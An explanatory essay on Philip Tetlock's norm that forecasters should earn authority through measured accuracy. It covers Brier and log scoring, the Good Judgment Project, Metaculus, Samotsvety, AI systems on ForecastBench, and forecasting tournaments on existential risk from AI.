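# Tetlock's norm that forecasters earn authority through measured accuracy

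## Tetlock's case for scoring forecasts, and how the scores work

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent some forty years measuring how well people predict political and economic events. That work led to a norm about whom to believe. People who predict public events should state probabilities, let others record them, and be scored once the outcome is known. Others should then trust them according to their scores, and give much less weight to their titles, fame and fluency.

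Tetlock's work began in the 1980s, when highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would come next. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock wondered what the word "expert" could mean if such disagreement was possible. Events did little to settle the quarrel, partly because analysts made forecasts too vague to refute. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context.

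Even clear misses do forecasters little harm. They tend to reply that the event almost happened, or that it will happen yet. Tetlock wrote *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his 2005 book, in the year after the invasion of Iraq, and collected replies from the invasion's supporters, who had predicted weapons of mass destruction that had not turned up. Some said searchers would still find the weapons. Others said the weapons had gone to Syria, or that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been "the right mistake".

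Laid out as an argument, the norm runs like this:

1. It is possible to measure how accurate a person's forecasts of public events are.
2. Accuracy is a stable trait, so people who do well on one set of questions do well on the next.
3. Accuracy carries over to questions that nobody has scored.
4. So measured accuracy should govern how far we trust a forecaster.

Each step can fail. Many political disputes have no answer to score. One of Tetlock's own examples is whether Truman was right to drop the atomic bombs, which depends on guesses about what Japan would otherwise have done and on how one weighs lives. Good scores might be mostly luck. Forecasting skill might extend to questions about the next few months but not the next fifty years. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the three premises alone, because people go to experts for more than forecasts. In favor of scoring, Tetlock and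 Gardner argue in *Superforecasting* (2015) that governments and companies pay for forecasts with no track record, while no baseball manager would hire a player without looking at the statistics.

### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's initial evidence came from a study that ran for about twenty years, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and asked them for probabilities on questions inside and outside their own fields. Most accounts put the total at about 28,000 forecasts. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) gives 82,361, nearly three times as many, probably because a typical question had three possible answers and the larger figure counts a probability for each.

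Jason Collins's online summary, *Expert Political judgment*, gives example questions, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert spread ten points over the three answers according to how likely each seemed.

Tetlock then compared the experts with several rivals. The crudest, represented by the famous dart-throwing chimpanzee, gave every answer a one-in-three chance. The experts barely beat it. They did slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models beat everybody, according to Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. The experts did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but little or no better than well-informed people from outside the field.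 Menand's review of the book for the *New Yorker*, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's verdict that contributors to top journals read emerging situations no better than journalists or "attentive readers of the New York Times".

The experts were also far too confident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they rated 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives* quotes figures showing that optimists gave a 65% chance to good outcomes that happened about 15% of the time, while pessimists gave a 70% chance to bad outcomes that happened about 12% of the time.

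Style of thinking separated the better forecasters from the worse, while years of experience, political ideology and access to classified information did not. Tetlock called the two styles "fox" and "hedgehog", after Isaiah Berlin's essay on Tolstoy, which draws on the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply a single framework everywhere and often call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many sources, often say "however" and change their minds more readily. When events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% of the distance that Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability on new evidence) prescribed, and hedgehogs about 19%. As a group, the hedgehogs did clearly worse than the chimp. The foxes beat it, and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same rule too, though not by much. However, Tschoegl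 and Armstrong note that Tetlock could push more foxes than hedgehogs into giving probabilities that added up to more than one.

According to Menand's review, in the passage reproduced in the World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future*, the more renowned and self-confident forecasters were, the less accurate they were. Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues give a milder reading of the book in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011), where popularity made forecasters more confident but not more accurate. Tetlock's explanation is that television producers favor confident guests. A guest who is sure that Saudi Arabia faces a fundamentalist coup makes better television than one who thinks the status quo will probably hold. If he is right, fame and error will go together even where fame doesn't change how anyone thinks.

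Tetlock's work is best known for the claim that experts do no better than a dart-throwing chimp, an image he used himself and later tired of. Tetlock and Gardner write that the average expert did little better than guessing on *many* of his questions. Experts most easily beat chance when they looked one year ahead, and came close to the chimp's level at three to five years. The comparison is therefore roughly fair to the average expert on the longer-range questions, but it underrates that expert on the shorter-range ones and overrates hedgehogs. By Tetlock's account, the British politician Michael Gove cited the book to support his claim during the Brexit campaign that Britain had had enough of experts. Tetlock called that a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

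Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity to get them to take part in the study. The book therefore ranks styles of thinking rather than named people, and it didn't help readers decide which columnist to believe.

### How the scores work

The standard measure comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For yes-or-no questions, take the gap between the probability given and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the questions:

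$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The result runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1. The older form adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, the "no" as well as the "yes". On a yes-or-no question that doubles the score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2. Both forms are still in use, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which form each one uses. The older form can also handle three-way questions like Tetlock's, on which the chimp scores 0.67.

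Why square the gap? Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so the forecaster does best to report what he or she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper", and many natural-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who thought an event 60% likely would do best to report 100%.

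Now take four events, of which three happen, and three forecasters who each give the same probability every time:

- Always 90%: (3 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.21
- Always 70%: (3 × 0.09 + 0.49) / 4 = 0.19
- Always 50%: (4 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.25

The 70% forecaster wins narrowly, because a single miss gives the 90% forecaster a penalty of 0.81. But four questions are too few to show which forecaster is better. If each event had a 90% chance, at least one of the four would still fail to happen about a third of the time, and the worse forecaster would then come out ahead. Even if the true chance is 75% each time, which makes the 70% forecaster clearly better, it takes about 300 independent questions before the expected difference in their scores is twice its standard error. Tetlock had roughly a hundred forecasts per expert, which is too few to rank individuals reliably but plenty to compare large groups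 of them.

A Brier score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Discrimination, which is most of what people want from a forecaster, is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Somebody who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and the forecast is useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The three forecasters above have no discrimination either, since each gives all four events the same probability. Their scores differ only in calibration, which here is the squared distance between that probability and the 75% of events that happened. A fourth forecaster who gave 90% to the three events that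 happened and 30% to the one that did not would score 0.03.

The log score takes the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, usually with the sign changed so that lower is better. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it penalizes confident misses far more heavily. If an event happens that one forecaster put at 10% and another at 1%, their Brier penalties are similar, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their log penalties, using natural logarithms, are 2.3 and 4.6. A forecaster who had said 0% would take an infinite log penalty. The choice between the scores depends on how much one cares about the difference between "unlikely" and "practically impossible", which matters most for very rare events.

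Neither score accounts for how hard the questions were. In Harford's example, it is easier to predict whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. A forecaster who sticks to questions like the first will get a good Brier score. Relative scores address this by comparing each person with others who answered the same questions. Someone who scores 0.20 where the typical forecaster scored 0.24 has shown more skill than someone who scores 0.03 where the typical forecaster scored 0.02. But a relative score also depends on how good the other forecasters are, so beating a weak group is little evidence of skill.

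### Scoring pundits by name

In 2011, Donaldson and colleagues, five students at Hamilton College in New York State, tried to score pundits and politicians by name, which Tetlock's promise of anonymity had ruled out. They searched newspaper columns and Sunday talk-show transcripts from September 2007 to December 2008, a period chosen around the US elections, for predictions these people had made of their own accord. They found 472 predictions by 26 people, according to the summary of *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* Each person gained a point for a prediction that leaned the right way, lost a point for one that leaned the wrong way, and got nothing for a hedge. The students divided each person's total by their number of predictions and multiplied by ten.

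The economist and *New York Times* columnist Paul Krugman came first, with 15 of 17 predictions right, one wrong and one hedged, for a score of 8.2. The columnist Cal Thomas came last. Only nine of the 26 did better than a coin toss, according to Hamilton College's *Welcome to beat the press*. The finding that liberals scored higher than conservatives made headlines.

High scores in the study are often weak evidence of forecasting skill. Politicians predict victory for their own side, so Democrats scored well when their party won the 2008 elections, as the study notes of three high scorers, Ed Rendell, Chuck Schumer and Nancy Pelosi. Many predictions were also very safe. The sample included Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson's "We will work through this." Kathleen Parker made the top category on six predictions, a record the students' own test could not distinguish from coin-tossing. That test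 was itself too lenient, because it used the chance of getting exactly so many right instead of that many or more, although Krugman's result easily survives the correction.

Daniel (2011), in *Scoring the pundits*, welcomed the exercise but pointed to a deeper fault in the scoring rule, which gave every prediction equal weight, however confident the pundit sounded. The rule is therefore not proper in the sense above, because a pundit who is 51% sure gains, on average, by predicting as firmly as one who is 99% sure. The students had coded the strength of each pundit's language on a five-point scale and could have used it to build a better score, but the published ranking counted "likely" and "certain" the same. Daniel also thought the score missed the worst offenders, pundits who go on being wrong after the facts are in.

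The obvious remedy is for pundits to state probabilities themselves. Sam Winter-Levy and Jacob Trefethen proposed in Good Authority in 2015 that each pundit make one testable prediction a week, or about fifty a year. At that rate, by the arithmetic above, it would take about six years to tell the 70% forecaster from the 90% one. It is also hard to see why famous pundits would agree. Replying to Gardner and Tetlock in the online magazine Cato Unbound in July 2011, the economist Robin Hanson reported that a large media firm had dropped a project to collect pundits' track records because readers supposedly were not interested. He suspected that people follow pundits largely for the pleasure of associating with impressive people, and care less about accuracy than they pretend. Gardner and Tetlock largely agreed with him about the incentives. A star columnist who enters a fair contest will probably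 do no better than the column's readers, and so would risk a reputation for almost no gain.

### Early objections

The economist Bryan Caplan admired *Expert Political Judgment* but thought its sample of questions was biased against the experts. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, written soon after the book came out, he cited the book's methodological appendix, which required questions to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. That test removes questions on which a field solidly agrees. Caplan argued that the remaining questions show experts to be overconfident about the controversies in their fields but don't test the fields' core findings. The answer format also helped random guessing. As Collins observes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, no option let anyone forecast GDP growth of a million per cent, so random guesses could never be very far off.

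Tetlock later conceded much of this objection when he insisted that "many" questions are not all questions. The objection limits what one can conclude about expertise in general, but it weakens the comparisons within the study much less, because foxes, hedgehogs and the more-of-the-same rule were all scored on the same questions. The difficulty of those questions can explain why experts did badly, but not why a mechanical rule did slightly better.

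Others said that forecasting was never the experts' job. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) wrote that expertise is an unusual accumulation of facts about a subject and doesn't include a reliable method for turning those facts into predictions. In the Cato debate, the economist John Cochrane made the related point that economists spend most of their time on conditional questions, such as how much GDP would rise if Congress passed a trillion-dollar stimulus. He compared asking them whether unemployment will fall next quarter to asking a physicist who studies tornadoes whether it will rain at the weekend. He argued that hedgehogs do well on conditional questions, and gave the example of Milton Friedman, who in 1968 used one simple theory to predict correctly that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down.

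Gardner and Tetlock replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that Cochrane's idea was reasonable but very hard to test, because governments seldom adopt a policy exactly as the forecaster meant it, which leaves room for excuses. They also gave two reasons to doubt it: experts are no better at predicting changes of policy than at predicting economic or military outcomes, and they get worse as they judge longer chains of events. Neither reason fully answers Cochrane, whose economist claims to know what follows *if* the stimulus passes and need not know whether it will pass. Hanson came closer by suggesting that many conditional forecasts be collected and that those whose conditions come true be scored. That would take far more forecasts than Tetlock's study, which was already a huge effort, and it would still not separate the effect of a policy from the circumstances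 that led a government to adopt it. The early evidence for the norm therefore provides almost no test of this conditional knowledge. Tetlock has since said that experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures.

Bueno de Mesquita did claim to forecast, using game theory, and told the same debate that the CIA and others credited methods like his with about 90% accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock applied the norm to this claim, asking how his model would do on questions chosen by a neutral referee, under scoring rules fixed in advance, and whether it could beat a plain average of the judgments of the same experts who supplied its data. Without such a comparison, the 90% could reflect either great skill or easy questions. Bueno de Mesquita said he was happy to be tested and had already sent Tetlock dozens of his students' forecasts.

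The remaining objection is that some mistakes do more harm than others. A Brier score penalizes a false alarm and a miss of the same size equally, but a government may prefer ten false alarms to one surprise attack. Gardner and Tetlock grant that bold hedgehogs account for a disproportionate share of the spectacular hits but also raise many false alarms, and that whether the hits justify the false alarms "is a value judgment". Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), propose separating the assessment of accuracy from that value judgment. They imagine two analysts who are equally good at telling stable regimes from unstable ones. One sounds the alarm early and the other late, because they fear different errors. Critics who punish the first for crying wolf and then the second for missing a coup only push analysts back and forth between the two errors,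 without improving anyone's ability to tell the regimes apart.

Probabilities allow a cleaner division of labour. The forecaster reports 15%, and the official decides whether 15% is enough to act on. If a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the official should act on anything above 10%. A forecaster who inflates the number to be on the safe side takes over the official's decision without telling anyone, and will also get a worse score.

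This works well for someone who relies on one forecaster. Most serious users consult several, and Tschoegl and Armstrong defend the hedgehog for that case. Tschoegl had spent six years in Tokyo as a bank's economist, and the fund managers he advised wanted a sense of the range of possible outcomes as well as a best guess. As a rule of thumb, he said, they talked to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one. Tetlock's data suggest that including the two hedgehogs does little harm to the average forecast, since their errors roughly cancel. A hedgehog with a poor Brier score may therefore still be worth consulting for drawing attention to an outcome that the foxes left out.

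## What the track records show: the Good Judgment Project, Metaculus, Samotsvety and AI systems

On a new set of questions, forecasters who did well by luck should fall back toward the average much more than those who did well by skill. *Expert Political Judgment* had only about a hundred forecasts from each person, too few to test this for individuals. That test came in 2011, with funding from US intelligence.

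### The intelligence agencies' tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament between five university teams. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by the end of November 2011. Teams could use any method they liked, and the team with the lowest Brier score, on the older scale from 0 to 2, won. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the questions were meant to have reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, so that nobody could score well just by making safe predictions.

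The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won easily. Its Brier score was 60% lower than the official control group's in the first year and 78% lower in the second, and it beat the rival universities by 30% to 70%. Its size helped; Mellers told Luckbox, in *The Superforecasters*, that the project had recruited more people than the other teams.

The project also ran experiments on its own volunteers, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe. It assigned people at random to work alone or in online teams, and to take or skip about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught them to start from base rates, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. At the end of the first year the project took its 60 best performers, roughly the top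 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five elite teams. These are the average Brier scores for the second year, by when in a question's life people made the forecast:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
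| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by 8%, and teamwork cut the error of untrained people by 18%. An 8% gain is modest, but a lot for 45 minutes of reading. Kokotajlo reports that training helped in all four years.

Superforecasters made about half the error of untrained people working alone. The Good Judgment Project put all its top performers into elite teams and left no comparable group to carry on as before, so it is hard to tell how much of their lead came from the skill they brought and how much from working together.

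The project's official entries were aggregate forecasts. Its most accurate method took recent forecasts from selected volunteers and gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests. It then "extremized" the result by pushing it toward 0 or 1. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only some of the evidence and is therefore cautious, so their average is less extreme than the forecast of someone with all the evidence would be. Squaring the odds, for example, turns an average of 70% into 84%.

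The clearest figures on how much aggregation helps come from after the tournament. In *Superforecasters*, Karvetski (2021) compared superforecasters with users of a public site on 108 questions. The superforecasters' average error was 0.166, 36% lower than the public's 0.259. When Karvetski combined each group's forecasts, the errors fell to 0.146 and 0.195, a difference of 25%. Aggregation removed about a quarter of the public's error but only an eighth of the superforecasters', and the public's combined forecasts were still less accurate than the average superforecaster's. Karvetski was writing for Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' services. The public users also answered fewer than three of the questions each, compared with 25 for the superforecasters, so a difference in effort probably explains part of the gap.

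### Skill or luck

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 volunteers through the tournament's first two years and 199 questions, using relative scores. A person's results on different questions were closely related, which they would not be if accuracy were luck. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such consistency where 1 is perfect, was 0.88.

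The differences also appeared early. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, who had answered about 15 questions on average. The groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the two years. Fifteen answers are far too few to judge one person, but averaging over 100 people cancels most of the luck.

For individuals, Kokotajlo gives a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next, which is high for something that many people thought was pure chance. Kokotajlo also says that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. That is more than the correlation implies, because if scores followed a bell curve, only about a quarter of the top 2% would still be in the top 2% a year later. The elite teams probably explain much of the difference, since the project had grouped its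 best forecasters together in the meantime. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters defied regression toward the mean two years in a row, and the teams probably explain much of that too. Some superforecasters had surely been lucky, but the teams could have raised everyone's accuracy enough to hide it.

People who did well on one region, question format or time span also tended to do well on the others. This gives some support to the claim that accuracy carries over to unscored questions, although no question in the study stayed open for more than 14 months. Intelligence and political knowledge modestly predicted accuracy, but whether people called themselves foxes or hedgehogs did not. That fits poorly with Tetlock's earlier finding, though a single self-rating is a crude measure of thinking style.

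### The 30% claim

Superforecasters are best known for beating intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. The claim first appeared in November 2013, in David Ignatius's *Washington Post* column "More Chatter Than Needed". Citing a participant in the Good Judgment Project, Ignatius wrote that its top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts.

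In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the researchers Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin trace the claim to an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, the only study they found that makes the comparison. The study's data run from August 2013 to May 2014, so Ignatius must have had earlier results, apparently from a leak.

The analysts in Goldstein's study traded on a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. This one ran on the intelligence agencies' classified network and used points instead of money. The market scored 0.23, and the Good Judgment Project's best aggregate scored 0.15, 35% lower. That aggregate drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc. confirmed to Leech and Yagudin that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

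So the comparison was between two ways of combining opinions as much as between two groups of people. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Leech and Yagudin, IFP, 2023) reports that in a fair comparison the volunteers led by only 10%, which was not statistically significant. On those figures, better aggregation accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.08 gap. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

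The result still supports measuring forecasters' accuracy, because the winning method gave extra weight to people with good records. It is weak evidence about whether amateurs know better than experts. The forecasting researcher Christian Ruhl pointed out in a comment on the review that outsiders don't know whether the analysts kept to their own subjects. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

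Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compare good forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In another, on 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters did 3% better than the experts' average, and experts with forecasting experience did best. Even *Expert Political Judgment* is weaker evidence on this question than most people remember, because the "dilettantes" who matched its specialists were experts in neighboring fields.

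Accuracy did not earn either system much authority inside the government. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the classified market or the tournament. The market had collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, yet one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. The market's funding ran out in 2020. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use forecasts like the tournament's in finished reports. Asked how such projects could survive, 60% pointed to bureaucratic politics and 56% to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. Just under half mentioned doubt or ignorance about how accurate the forecasts were.

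### Metaculus and the accuracy of crowds

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can forecast. It combines users' forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent entries. It compares forecasters by peer score, a relative version of the log score. The community prediction has averaged a peer score of 14.8, which means it gave the actual outcome about 16% more probability than a typical user did. If it were ranked as a user, it would have been in the site's top 10 over every two-year period since 2016. A handful of people beat it, but a reader who can't identify them in advance does better to follow the community prediction.

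Metaculus users can be slow to recognize a risk, though. US intelligence was calling the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Metaculus users did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February, according to IFP. On February 18, days before the battle for Kyiv, forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. But Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting US cases and deaths from COVID-19.

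*The knowability of the future* covers a much larger sample of collective forecasts, about a million resolved prediction-market contracts from four platforms, in twelve domains, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events given a certain probability happened at about that rate. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published what appears to be the same study in October 2026. EconoTimes, in *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, reported that closer analysis had found consistent over- or underestimation in some "highly consequential areas", but did not name them. Both findings can be true because opposite errors cancel. If events given 70% happen 60% of the time in one field and 80% in another, calibration over the two together can look perfect. Good calibration across all the contracts is therefore only weak evidence of good calibration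 in any one subject.

### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters, co-led by Yagudin, whose estimates on AI and nuclear war have drawn wide attention. Its reputation rests largely on its results in a contest first called CSET-Foretell and later INFER. Samotsvety reports finishing first in 2020, with a relative score of -0.912 (lower is better) against -0.062 for the next team, and again in 2021, with -3.259 against -0.889.

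The 2021 score of -3.259 must be a total rather than an average per question, because even on the older Brier scale nobody can beat others by more than 2 on average. (An earlier version of the page gave -2.43 and -1.039 for the same year, perhaps because more questions resolved later.) Totals favor teams that answer more questions. A team that beats the field by 0.03 on each of 100 questions gets -3, while one that beats it by 0.1 on each of 20 gets only -2, although the second team is much more accurate per question. Samotsvety clearly won, and winning two years running is hard to attribute to luck, but the scores don't show that it was nearly four times as good as the runner-up.

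The members' own results on Good Judgment's public site are better evidence of accuracy per question. Twelve members list their average Brier score next to the median, and their errors are between 18% and 37% lower than the median. That is a strong record, but a group of this kind tends to recruit people because they have scored well, and some of that success will have been luck.

### AI systems

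*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events and reported that expert human forecasters beat the best language model. By July 2026 the gap had closed or nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several models forecast, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

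Half of the ForecastBench comparison uses "dataset questions", which suit machines because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. ForecastBench generates these automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. AI had matched superforecasters on them by May. The "market questions", taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, more often call for judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system now ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on those too.

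"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". It means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, and noisy data may fail to rule it out even when accuracy differs. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute warned that the margins of error overlap, that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It has to estimate how superforecasters would do on today's questions, and that estimate gets less reliable with time.

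Good Judgment Inc. took up this last point in its reply, *Not So Fast*. It argued that AI systems keep improving, while the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024 and came from superforecasters who worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions. The tournament experiments support the company's point about the value of teams. But the institute compared AI with the *median* superforecaster prediction, so the human side did get some of the benefit of aggregation. The company also complained that many market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are very different from those its clients ask.

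Its most serious criticism is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. One model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts on the benchmark, partly supports this concern. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than a program that simply repeated the market price would have, and none scored significantly better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. A high score on market questions is therefore poor evidence of independent judgment, though these results don't prove that the best systems copy.

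Good Judgment's evidence that its superforecasters do better than markets is weak. It cites forecasts of US interest rates, where superforecasters put the chance of a September 2025 cut at 100% while the market put it in the low 90s. They were right, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved their Brier score only very slightly, and under the log score they would have received an infinite penalty if they had been wrong.

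Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. In its mid-2025 contest, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question, meaning they gave the actual outcomes about 22% more probability. The lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026, too small to distinguish from chance, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, and 0.26 in summer 2026. Metaculus' earlier statement, quoted by Good Judgment, that the professionals led every contest "by a large margin" was no longer true.

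Bots look even better on some leaderboards because they answer more questions, which is also why Samotsvety's totals look so lopsided. In Metaculus's spring 2026 cup, a Metaculus bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, inside the top 3%. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

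The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects the results of a single round to become outdated, as the last one's did, and would prefer an ongoing contest in which people and machines keep updating their forecasts on questions that decision-makers choose.

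## Scored forecasters and domain experts on AI

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that closed within about a year. Nobody can earn a score by correctly predicting human extinction, because no forecaster would survive it. Yet extinction caused by AI is one of the subjects on which superforecasters and domain experts disagree most. If accuracy carries over to unscored questions, the superforecasters' much lower estimates deserve more trust than the experts'. Since 2022, Tetlock and his colleagues have been testing whether it does.

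### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Over four stages, participants made forecasts and then refined them in teams. An older post by the institute and Rose Hadshar swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts, although its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

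Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback comes slowly and good stand-ins for the distant outcome are hard to find. The organizers therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for questions beyond 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and was scored on the accuracy of those predictions. The organizers also offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

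The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These are the median probabilities that AI would cause each one by a given year:

| Outcome | Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
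| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for the period to 2030, but only eight times for the period to 2100. This suggests the groups disagreed more about how soon AI might kill everyone than about whether it ever would. Participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Those who gave high estimates listed possible means, from engineered diseases to nuclear weapons, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once.

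Different expectations about when AI will become powerful explain only a little of the gap. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

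Four months of debate barely moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they had little reason to fear an embarrassing score. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Practical problems with the debate are another possible explanation. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants complained of hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

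Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. This is weaker support for the skeptics than it appears, because the superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting one another. Hadshar notes that the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small circle who have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may simply know each other's views.

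### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a more intensive project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what they really disagree about. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

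Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined to include a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six credited the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, not the skeptics' arguments.

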